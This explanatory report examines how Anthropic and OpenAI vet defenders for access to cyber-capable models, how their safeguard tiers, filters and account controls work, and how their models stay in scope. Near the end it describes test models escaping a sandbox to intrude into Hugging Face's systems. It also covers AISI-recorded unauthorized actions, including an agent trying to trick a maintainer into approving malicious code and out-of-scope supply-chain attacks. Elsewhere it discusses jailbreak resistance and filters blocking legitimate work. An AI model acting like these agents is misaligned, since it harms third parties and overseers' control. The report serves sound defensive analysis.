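A regional hospital can easily prove its identity and the importance of its work. It may have more trouble proving competence, because it may have nobody whose main job is security, and it may also struggle to meet the account rules. The hospital can authorize tests of its own network, but it may not be able to authorize tests of a medical scanner's software that belongs to the manufacturer, or of patient records hosted by another company. If the hospital relies on outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to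 apply instead.

The hospital may be better off with a product that uses the model in the background. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from letting users direct the model themselves. Someone who receives only a security alert or a proposed patch can't ask the model for an exploit. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced a similar move, expanding a programme for security companies that build the models into their own products and services. Such a product lets the developer vet one supplier instead of hundreds of hospitals, but the hospital still needs someone to install the patches.

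The last case is a consultant who tests clients' systems. Anthropic's basic approval covers independent bug bounty research and "internal use", meaning work on the applicant's own code, products and infrastructure. For client work, the consultant needs a second approval for each service she offers. In the usual arrangement, which Anthropic calls a managed service, her staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A company officer has to sign off, and Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. A freelance penetration tester without a company can't apply for penetration testing, because it falls under Red Team Access, which isn't open to individuals.

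OpenAI lets users test a system that belongs to someone else if the owner has explicitly agreed, but ordinary Daybreak access is for internal use only and may not serve customers. A consultant with her client's written permission therefore seems to satisfy the first rule and break the second. She should probably apply through OpenAI's partner route for managed and advisory services, in which the partner's trained staff operate the model and customers receive the results.

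### What stricter screening costs

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them (1%) are malicious. If reviewers catch 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 10% of the honest ones, they admit five malicious applicants and refuse 990 of the 9,900 honest ones.

Only about one in 1,800 of the people admitted is malicious, but 91% of the people refused are honest. This is because honest applicants are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces far more mistakes than reviewers make about malicious applicants.

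One response to the five malicious users is to require more evidence from applicants. If reviewers score that evidence and admit everyone above a pass mark, raising the mark refuses more honest applicants as well as more malicious ones. Honest applicants score higher on average, but the groups overlap because some good researchers have thin records and some criminals have real passports, companies and certificates.

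The table shows what happens if the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width. The 95% row is the original example.

| Malicious applicants caught | Malicious users admitted | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | about 180 |
| 90% | 10 | 495 |
| 95% | 5 | 990 |
| 99% | 1 | about 2,700 |

As screening gets stricter, it rejects more honest applicants for each additional malicious one it stops. Raising the share of malicious applicants stopped from 80% to 90% shuts out about 30 more honest applicants for each additional malicious one, and raising it from 95% to 99% shuts out more than 400. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm one malicious user can do with the model, which is a good reason to screen more strictly for a model that writes exploits than for one that only reviews code.

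Reviewers can reject fewer honest firms while also admitting fewer criminals only if they find evidence that better separates the two. An entry in a public registry does this if honest firms can get it easily and criminals can't fake it. Asking for a longer essay about the applicant's plans probably doesn't, since a criminal can write one too.

Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days. An honest applicant who forgot a document can then get in, but the wait doesn't help a researcher who has no employer. If a malicious applicant had an independent 5% chance of admission each time, five attempts would give a 23% chance of getting in. Reviewers should be able to reduce this chance by comparing new applications with old ones.

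Honest applicants with little documentation are also more likely to be refused than other honest applicants. In the hard cases, these were the independent researcher and the new firm. Offering a lower tier of access reduces the harm of a wrongful refusal, but how much depends on how useful that tier is.

### The complaint about Daybreak Blue

Some researchers say the lower tier isn't useful enough. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, TechCrunch journalist Tim Fernholz describes the experience of Max Justicz, the chief technology officer of a robotics startup, who does security work as a hobby. Justicz had once found a bug in software used by Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Through Daybreak Blue, he asked GPT-5.6 Sol to search the same code for bugs at least as serious. Two hours later, it had found one that could let attackers take control of servers. He reported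 it to the Debian Project, which maintains the software, and Debian issued a patch.

Justicz said he joined Daybreak by uploading a photo of his driving licence. A rule that admitted only professionals would have kept him out, and the bug might have remained. His case supports a light identity check, although a malicious applicant can also upload a driving licence.

He complained that OpenAI seemed to have "nerfed" Daybreak Blue, making it worse at finding vulnerabilities. Security professionals complained more broadly that they can't use the best technology freely, while criminals can download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) had already reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

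Fernholz reports no direct reply from OpenAI to these complaints. When it announced GPT-6 Cyber, the company said it aimed to "dramatically expand Daybreak" to organisations of every size, independent researchers and open-source maintainers. It also says it is working to reduce refusals by GPT-6 Astra in the Blue tier. In both statements, OpenAI promises wider access later without disputing that Blue is limited now.

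Justicz's impression that Blue got worse is one user's experience, without measurements. There is better evidence that Blue users miss out on newer models, since in November OpenAI reduced refusals in Blue for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol but kept the standard safeguards for Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. Blue is also severely limited for advanced work. In an OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 2% of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits, while the specialised model in the Red tier completed 95%.

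An independent researcher can download open models as easily as a criminal can, so the limits on Blue don't leave her with worse tools than an attacker who uses those models. But the limits do take away the advantage that restricted access was supposed to give her. Open models trailed the best closed ones when AISI compared them in July, but they are still more useful to her for requests that Blue refuses outright.

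### Who gets help with the cost

Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploits. A volunteer would find that much harder to afford than a bank would, so both companies subsidise access.

Anthropic's largest offer came with Project Glasswing. Quartz (2026) reported that the company set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for its Mythos model. Only defenders with access to Mythos could use the credits, so the offer did not help those Anthropic had left out.

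In August Anthropic added the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. The grants can pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating work in ways that other projects can copy, and redesigning software to remove whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to begin with a few large grants, so a volunteer is more likely to benefit through an organisation that receives one than to receive one directly.

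OpenAI's offer is much larger. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI wants defenders to use the subsidised access within six months, or by early March 2027. It starts with the United States and gives priority to organisations with few security resources, including:

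- water systems and electric grid operators
- state and local governments
- community and regional banks
- nonprofits and open-source maintainers

The regional hospital could apply as an operator of critical infrastructure, or as a nonprofit if it is one. A public hospital might eventually get help through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an American body that helps thousands of public organisations with security. OpenAI's pilot with the centre offers access, training and hands-on help, but begins with a small group of public bodies and water systems. The list of priorities doesn't include new testing firms or independent researchers who maintain no software.

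OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that an expression of interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. A week after the $1 billion announcement, however, OpenAI said it would approve every verified US government entity, from federal agencies to tribal governments, for Daybreak Blue. It waived their monthly licence fee of $15 per user and halved their usage costs, but kept Daybreak Red at the standard commercial price.

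The headline value of the credits overstates what the companies are giving up, because a developer sets the price of its own credits and pays less than that to run the model. Credits also can't pay volunteers for the time they spend checking reports and writing fixes. Anthropic gave open-source security organisations $4 million in direct donations through Project Glasswing. That money can pay for people's time, but it is about a ninth of the size of the Defender Advantage Fund.

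## What each level of access unlocks

Approval changes which hacking-related requests a model will answer, and at OpenAI it can also change which model the user may run. How much a user gains depends on how the developer built the tier.

### How developers build a tier

The most direct way to offer different levels of access is to put one model behind two sets of filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with strict safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and gives vetted users access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those areas.

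Anthropic's filter on another model, Claude Opus 5, works in two stages, according to the security company NeuralTrust. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a second language model trained to classify them. Running that second model on every conversation would presumably cost too much. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when the filter blocks a cybersecurity request to Fable 5.2, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The user may therefore get a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

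With this method, Anthropic can loosen the filters for one customer without retraining the model. But every public account has the full model behind it, so anyone who got past Fable's filters would in effect be using Mythos. Tricks that get a model to answer what its safeguards should stop are called jailbreaks, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" of Fable.

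Even when no filter blocks a request, the model itself can refuse it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, so an attacker who got around the ordinary GPT-5.5's refusals would have had nearly the same ability as someone using GPT-5.5-Cyber.

That is less true of GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be better at security work as well as more permissive. Someone who defeats the safeguards on the public GPT-6 Astra doesn't get any abilities GPT-6 Cyber gained from its additional training. But specialist models become outdated quickly. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, less than nine months after releasing it.

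A developer can also limit what users receive from the model. Anthropic's large business customers can use Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and runs on Mythos 5.2, without joining the verification programme. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, the product returns only certain outputs, such as a vulnerability or a patch, and rejects requests to steal data. A person has to approve each fix.

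### One request at every level

Suppose the missing length check in the username server is publicly known, and the server's owner wants to know how serious it is. She knows that sending 200 As crashes the program. She asks a model to write an exploit that runs code on her own server, and to try it.

If a user without approval asks for an exploit, Fable 5.2's filter blocks the request and sends it to Opus 4.8. In OpenAI's example from May, the company's ordinary model didn't produce an exploit either. The user can still have either company's public models review their source code and write the line that fixes it. If the fix is that easy, they may not need the exploit.

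Anthropic's Defense Access covers vulnerability "triage and validation", so the model should help her confirm the crash on a copy of the server. Red Team Access covers exploit development. The two kinds of work overlap. To judge how serious the bug is, she needs to know whether the extra characters can replace the address of the next instruction, and showing that they can is both validation and a large part of writing the exploit.

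OpenAI's limits were different in May, when vetted users could get a working exploit but not a live test. The November rules for Daybreak Blue, the nearest equivalent to that access, list triage and patch validation, while OpenAI now puts "proof-of-concept exploit development" under Daybreak Red. A Blue user who wants a working exploit might therefore now need Red, the next tier up.

With Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, the server's owner can ask for both the exploit and the live test. At OpenAI, she also has to select GPT-6 Cyber herself, because choosing the Red setting in an API request doesn't switch the model. She would need Specialized Access only if the server belonged to something like a power grid and Red Team Access still blocked her work.

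At every level of access, the model has to rely on the user's claim that the server is theirs. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it couldn't verify.

### The rules in late 2026

The table gives Anthropic's rules as of 2 December 2026 and OpenAI's as of 21 November, before OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Cyber.

| Level | Permitted work | Blocked or reserved for a higher level | Models |
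|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, no approval | Code review, threat modelling, finding flaws in the user's own source code, patching known flaws, triaging alerts | Penetration testing and exploit writing; filters may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation | Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, with standard safeguards |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, writing rules to detect attacks, triaging and validating vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Mythos 5.2 and 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
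| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming, building attack tools, exploit development | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems, and other actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption | Same as Defense Access |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Whatever Anthropic prohibits in every tier | Same as Defense Access |
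| OpenAI standard | Threat modelling, code review, patching, general defensive work | Requests that standard safeguards catch, such as writing an exploit | General models, including GPT-6 Sol and Astra |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, triage, checking patches | Penetration testing, exploit development | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; standard safeguards on Astra and newer general models |
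| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research | Some safeguards remain | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with further approval; fewer refusals on general models, including Astra |

Anthropic offers the same four models in every tier, so moving up a tier changes only the safeguards. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid plan can apply to use Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to Glasswing in April. Filters should still block the exploit writing that made Mythos Preview alarming. In the upper tiers, an organisation may have up to 75 users with Red Team Access and 25 with Specialized Access, while Defense Access has no default limit.

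Approved users may not get access right away, because OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until someone turns it on. Anthropic turns on access automatically for individual plans, but on most of its business products an administrator has to assign it first.

Anthropic's October reform gave defenders access to more models but moved some work to a higher tier. The programme previously had a single level. In an email on 2 September, Anthropic told a user at the software company Fintable that its filters would no longer block "basic pentesting" and red teaming by default (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026). On newer models, such work now requires Red Team Access, which isn't open to individuals. Existing members keep their settings on older models, so some may find Opus 5 more helpful with a penetration test than the newer Opus 5.5.

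Anthropic's rules also depend on whether a user has a program's source code or only the compiled version that computers run. When it released Opus 5 in July, Anthropic let everyone use the model to search source code for vulnerabilities but blocked the same search in compiled programs, because attackers use that kind of search more often. An attacker usually has only the compiled version of a commercial product, but so does a hospital that bought it. The blogger thezvi remarked in *Claude Opus 5* that the rule favours companies that share only their compiled programs.

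The rule gives open-source software no such protection. Anyone can download the source code and ask a public model to find its flaws, since the model can't tell who owns the code. Anthropic's tiers therefore limit exploit writing much more than they limit the search for flaws. This fits the downloadable models of summer 2026, which lagged mainly at exploitation.

### What stays forbidden

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which knock a system offline), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose, though attackers can avoid this rule by not stating their purpose. Approval loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a red team gets no extra help with biology.

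Some of these prohibitions could hinder legitimate work. Companies pay testers to find out whether a website can withstand a flood of traffic, and Anthropic's list makes no exception for tests that the owner has requested. The username bug is also hard to classify, because triggering it knocks the server offline. That is ordinary validation when done to a laboratory copy but looks like a denial-of-service attack when done to a live service, and the list doesn't define the boundary between the two.

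OpenAI's prohibition depends more on permission. Its Cyber Abuse Policy forbids compromising the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system. The ban includes dual-use work that is malicious, unauthorized or beyond what the owner authorized. In May, OpenAI listed activities that its safeguards still blocked for vetted users, including credential theft, stealth and persistence (keeping control of a machine after breaking in). Red teams do all three with the owner's consent when they imitate a real intruder, so a team that needed help with them would have had good reason to seek approval beyond the first level.

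### Anthropic's test of its tiers

In October, Anthropic published a test of whether its settings produce different results. The test used CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation under realistic constraints. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of 10 challenges five times per setting, for 50 trials per setting. Help Net Security reported the results for three settings, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) added the success rate with no safeguards.

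| Setting | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50, at some point in the trial | 4 (8%) |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 (68%) |
| No safeguards | Not applicable | 67.6% |

Defense Access stopped most of the attacks, while Red Team Access let the model do about as well as it could without safeguards. ETV Bharat treats the 67.6% as the result for Specialized Access, but that tier still has some blocks, though the fewest of any tier, so its figure could be slightly different. OpenAI's own test showed a similarly wide gap between Daybreak Blue and the specialised model in Daybreak Red.

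The four successes under Defense Access deserve more attention than they got. The benchmark measures multistage attacks, which Anthropic reserves for a higher tier, so all four attempts probably should have failed. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, and the range is wider if the model's five attempts at a challenge tended to have the same result. All four successes might have come from one challenge that looked harmless, or from four different ones, which would be more worrying.

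ETV Bharat reported that the results made Anthropic confident that it could safely share advanced skills with more defenders. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and a filter that blocked every request, including harmless ones, would also have produced the perfect result seen without approval. To find out how often the filters get in the way of honest defenders, Anthropic would have to give the model ordinary defensive tasks, such as analysing malware, and count how many the filters blocked.

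The results also provide little evidence of how well the filters would resist a determined attacker, because the set of challenges was fixed and an attacker can keep changing approach. Without approval, the filter caught every trial at the first prompt, so the opening request must have made the task fairly obvious. An attacker could describe the operation as something else, or split it into small requests that each look routine.

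Anthropic tested only Opus 5.5, although every tier also includes Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports benchmark scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off therefore did better than the restricted Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also lists 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but notes that each company's scores come from different tasks, so that figure doesn't show which company has the stronger model.

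### How often the filters block permitted work

Both companies warn that approved users will sometimes be blocked from work their tier allows. Anthropic's warning covers all its tiers, and OpenAI's covers even Daybreak Red. OpenAI asks users who think it has blocked a clearly defensive request to send the exact message, the model and the time. Neither company states in its rules how often such blocks happen. In Anthropic's test, the Red Team setting had no blocks in 50 trials, but that result is consistent with a true block rate as high as 6%.

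Most of the published figures concern the public models. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This average can hide a serious problem for security workers. If 4% of sessions involved security work and the safeguards interrupted all of them and no others, the average would still be 4%.

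Anthropic then eased the filters for Opus 5. SecurityWeek reported in July that the company expected about 85% fewer interventions than with Fable 5. That is consistent with a benchmark result that thezvi cites. On FrontierBench, the trigger rate of Anthropic's classifiers fell from 42% with Fable 5 to 5% with Opus 5, while OpenAI's Sol classifiers never triggered. He noted that Opus 5 seemed about as resistant to attack as before, and asked why Anthropic couldn't apply the same improvement to Fable.

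According to Anthropic, Opus 5 was far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting vulnerabilities, so a mistaken approval would do less damage. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, and a mistaken approval would give someone Mythos 5's stronger exploitation ability. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, released in September, because the model was more capable, and accepted that the filters would keep blocking some harmless work.

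In November, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing and said the safeguards were just as robust, according to Help Net Security. That figure counts all blocks, including those that correctly stopped an attack. If attackers make up a small share of users, most of the drop probably came from fewer blocks on legitimate work. But without knowing how many requests Fable 5.1 blocked, defenders can't work out how often Fable 5.2 will still block their work.

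Interruptions do the most harm during an emergency. Hugging Face's responders ran into this problem when they investigated the attack on their company in July. Thezvi, who understood that they had used only the commercial version of Claude, was baffled that Hugging Face hadn't obtained an exemption through the verification programme and blamed the company. But even the lowest tier has a target review time of two days, so a company that first applies when it discovers a break-in may have to start its investigation with the public filters still in place.

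## Controls on approved users and on the model's own actions

Approval happens once, but an approved account can stay open for months. In that time, someone might steal the login, an employee might use the model on a system nobody agreed to test, or the company might let its own customers use it. The model can also exceed the scope of an authorization, meaning the systems and actions it covers, without being told to. For example, an honest tester may direct the model at one server and it may attack a different one.

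Anthropic and OpenAI have controls for each of these dangers, and all of the controls have gaps.

| Danger | Main controls | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a login or key | Hardware keys, short-lived credentials, network allowlists | An intruder who already controls a computer inside the company |
| An employee misuses the model | Named workspaces, seat limits, background checks, monitoring | A trusted tester who hides what she is doing |
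| An approved company passes access on | Ban on customer use, separate approval for services | Staff who type in whatever a client asks for |
| The model exceeds its user's permission | Isolated test environments, limits on outgoing connections, human approval | A model that can break out of the environment |

### Stolen logins and keys

If a researcher types her password into a fake login page, whoever runs the page can sign in as her and will look to the developer like an approved user. A hardware key prevents this because it responds only to the genuine website and its secret never leaves the device. OpenAI doesn't accept passkeys (login credentials that replace passwords) stored on a phone or in a password manager, since they may exist in more than one place.

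These protections carry a real risk of locking out an honest user. If she loses her keys, she can start recovery with a code she saved earlier, but she then has to wait 48 hours. OpenAI's support staff can't shorten the wait or reset her password, and if she has lost the codes too, she may never get the account back. The policy is harsh but sensible, because an impostor could persuade support staff to reset an account. A researcher who expects to use the model in an emergency should register a second key.

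Programs usually identify themselves with an API key, a long password that works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic limits these keys to seven days for Defense Access, which gives a thief three and a half days of use on average if a theft is equally likely at any moment. In its developer console, Anthropic already bans API keys for the two upper tiers and will ban them for Defense Access from 15 December 2026. It recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which a program proves its identity through its own company's systems and receives a credential that soon expires, so there is no lasting password to steal.

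A network allowlist is a list of the internet addresses from which a company's requests may come. OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT* explains that the allowlist blocks requests from any other address, even if the sender has valid credentials. OpenAI requires one by default for API access to GPT-6 Cyber, so a thief couldn't use a copied key from home. The allowlist doesn't prevent misuse by an employee at her desk or by an intruder who sends requests through her computer.

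### Who can use the model inside an approved company

A company with 5,000 employees may have 20 who need a model that writes exploits. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the owner turns on Daybreak for particular groups of users or projects. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic allows the special access in the default project or workspace, where unrelated work tends to end up.

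In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users who sign in through ChatGPT also have to switch Daybreak on before making a request. This prevents accidents, such as a programmer running routine work with fewer safeguards than it needs. It does little against someone who has taken over an approved user's account, because they can switch Daybreak on too.

OpenAI also requires companies to use single sign-on for Daybreak Red. Employees log in through the company's own system, so when someone leaves, the company can cut off their access without having to close a separate OpenAI account.

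Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users and Specialized Access to 25, which lowers the chance that any account is compromised. If each account had a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 12% with 25 accounts, about 31% with 75, and over 99% with 1,000.

Anthropic counts every administrator as a user, even those who never use the model. A company that exceeds its user limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. In both upper tiers, a company may add only people on the team named in its application, so it can't give spare places to other departments.

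A malicious tester on that team would satisfy all of these rules, because she has a company laptop, a hardware key and a place on the list. To detect her, the company would have to rely on her background check and its own records, and the developer on whatever it can see of her prompts.

### Passing access to customers

OpenAI bans approved users from reselling Daybreak, building it into products for customers, or passing other people's requests through it. Otherwise, an approved firm could set up a website that sent anyone's prompts to the model, even though OpenAI had vetted only the firm.

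Both companies make an exception for managed services, where the firm's own staff operate the model. Anthropic also takes applications for what it calls constrained products, which customers can use for defensive work without directing the model or seeing its raw output. A scanner that returns a list of flaws could qualify. Anthropic allows these products only Defense Access, and it isn't yet accepting applications for products with an open prompt, such as chatbots. OpenAI allows companies including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks to build its restricted models into products and managed services, according to Axios.

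In a managed service, the developer approves the firm but may not know its clients, so part of the vetting falls to the firm. If a client asks for an exploit against a server that belongs to someone else, the developer relies on the firm's tester to ask for the owner's permission first. A careless tester would enter the request without asking.

The penalty for breaking these rules is losing access. Anthropic treats serving customers without approval as grounds for removal from the programme. Removal would be a serious penalty for a security firm that has built its business on the model, but not for a shell company that a criminal registered recently.

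### Failures on the developer's side

These rules bind customers, but the best-known breach of a restricted model went through one of the developer's own suppliers. On 21 April 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's account that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and had been using it for the two weeks since. According to Bloomberg's source, they had used it regularly but not for cybersecurity. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

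Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with previously leaked information about Anthropic's practices.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web, it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that vendor. A later bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), said that Anthropic had revoked the access and reported no other such problems.

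Access control failed at a supplier. A person with some legitimate access could reach, or help others reach, a model that none of them had approval to use. Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners played no part in this, and better application forms or stricter reviews of applicants would not have prevented it. The remedies are to limit contractors' access to what their jobs require and to check each connection to the model separately, instead of trusting anyone already inside the supplier's systems.

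The case also shows a limit of monitoring prompts. If the group really avoided security work, a system that searches prompts for signs of an attack would have found nothing. A record of who was connecting, and from where, would have been more likely to reveal the group. Anthropic said it was investigating a report, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that a journalist found out before the company did.

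Honest defenders can lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts and apologised. Those users had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval.

### Who may keep the prompts

Data retention means that the developer stores prompts and answers so that it can detect misuse. It creates a conflict between two security needs.

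The developer needs to see use over time because a single request often looks innocent. An attacker who wants an exploit for the username server could ask one day how the program stores names and the next day what is stored next to them in memory. A filter that judges each message separately might allow both questions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists other patterns that appear only across several interactions, such as repeated probing of the safeguards or coordination between accounts. Another example is an AI agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop, so records of use over time can also reveal misconduct by the model.

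The defender has good reason to object, because her prompts may contain her company's source code, a description of a flaw and a working exploit. Anyone who stole the developer's records would get all of it. OpenAI normally keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had introduced a 30-day policy for business customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the earlier numerical example, defenders needed two months to check flaws and prepare fixes, so at that pace every newly found flaw in a 30-day log would still lack a patch.

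Under zero data retention, OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. Automatic filters still check each request, but they can't compare it with earlier ones. Daybreak approval doesn't include zero retention, so a company has to request it separately and should confirm that zero retention covers the right project before sending anything sensitive.

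OpenAI's attempt at a compromise is Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the prompts and answers in storage it controls, and automated systems look for patterns across them. If these systems find something worrying, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the problem but not the text. The customer gets the full alert, can investigate it, and can choose to show OpenAI the relevant messages when appealing a penalty. OpenAI also described a version in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

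This arrangement should suit an honest company. The company probably keeps records of its own flaws already, so storing the prompts there adds less risk than storing a second copy at OpenAI would. The arrangement works less well if the customer is dishonest. OpenAI's staff can't read the messages to check whether an alert is a false alarm, and a customer who receives the full alert learns what set it off.

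OpenAI previewed the system on 19 August and planned to begin introducing it in September. It had published setup requirements by early November. By late November, a customer that wanted zero retention for a GPT-6 Cyber project generally had to use the system.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, for particular models, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. Staff may then read messages that the filters flag. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to legitimate businesses but also warns any customer who is misusing the model.

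Anthropic starts with stricter rules. Its verification programme requires data retention for everyone enrolled, and by default a person may review what the automatic systems flag. Anthropic plans an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. As of 2 December 2026, it was not yet generally available, and Anthropic was asking interested companies to register.

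In the meantime, an organisation that already has a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use every model in the programme with zero retention, but only for its own internal work. Companies that reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, depend on this exemption because Bedrock doesn't support the human review that Anthropic requires. In early December, a Daybreak Red customer could have both zero retention and monitoring over time, while a member of Anthropic's programme without an exemption had to let Anthropic keep the data.

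### When the model leaves its scope

None of these controls would have prevented the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The intruders its responders were investigating turned out to be OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability, and Digital Trends' *AI agents are already breaking the rules in cyber tests* reports that they escaped from the isolated environment and entered the systems that run Hugging Face's service. They were apparently after information about the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

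The user in this case was OpenAI, which would have passed any vetting process of its own. Nobody had stolen an account or asked for an attack on Hugging Face. One of the models was an internal research prototype, which OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and restricted after the incident. OpenAI also noted that the test environment gave the models no direct access to the internet, so they had to find their own way to reach it.

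Britain's AISI also recorded 19 unauthorized actions by models across 122 test runs, two of them by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick an open-source maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the models live internet access to measure what they could do under realistic conditions.

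The instructions may have been part of the problem. OpenAI reported that the prompt named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. But it didn't specify what they could do on the open internet, which AISI considers a possible cause. A human tester would probably understand that permission to download a tool isn't permission to attack the website that hosts it. The agents needed this limit in writing, and even that might not have been enough.

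### Why the rates can't be compared

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber in November, it reported that its cyber models had become much more reliable at staying in scope. According to IBTimes Australia, GPT-6 Cyber left its scope in 0.07% of the runs that OpenAI graded, while GPT-5.6-Cyber had done so in 5.51%. The figure matches the result of the ExploitGym Honeypot test, in which the model could exploit an out-of-scope service. But in September, AISI had reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model GPT-6 Cyber is based on, did far worse than its predecessor in a different test.

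| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What counted | Exploiting a service outside the scope | Completing a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside the scope |
| Newer model | GPT-6 Cyber: 0.07% | GPT-6 Astra, before release: 29.2% |
| Older model | GPT-5.6-Cyber: 5.51% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% |
| Conditions | No deployment safety instructions | OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off for Astra |

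In a supply-chain attack, the attacker targets software that the victim relies on rather than the victim itself. AISI's test was fully simulated, so no real supplier was at risk.

The rates for Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are not directly comparable, because the tests counted different acts and gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. The difference between the rates therefore does not show that Astra is about 400 times as likely to leave its scope. A model has little reason to leave the permitted route to its goal when that route is easy, but the same model may take a forbidden route if one is open and the permitted one is nearly hopeless. Each rate describes a model in a particular situation, and neither predicts what will happen on a hospital's network.

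The AISI figure also depends on skill, because it counts only completed attacks. Suppose two models each try a forbidden attack in 30% of runs. If one nearly always succeeds and the other succeeds in a fifth of its attempts, they will score about 30% and 6%. Part of Astra's higher rate may therefore come from being better at hacking. The completed attacks are just as harmful either way, but the higher rate alone doesn't show that the newer model is more likely to attempt forbidden attacks.

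OpenAI says Astra stays within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks. OpenAI and AISI could both be right if Astra behaves better in ordinary work and worse in a hard hacking exercise. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 had itself been more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended in coding tasks, although the rates were low for both.

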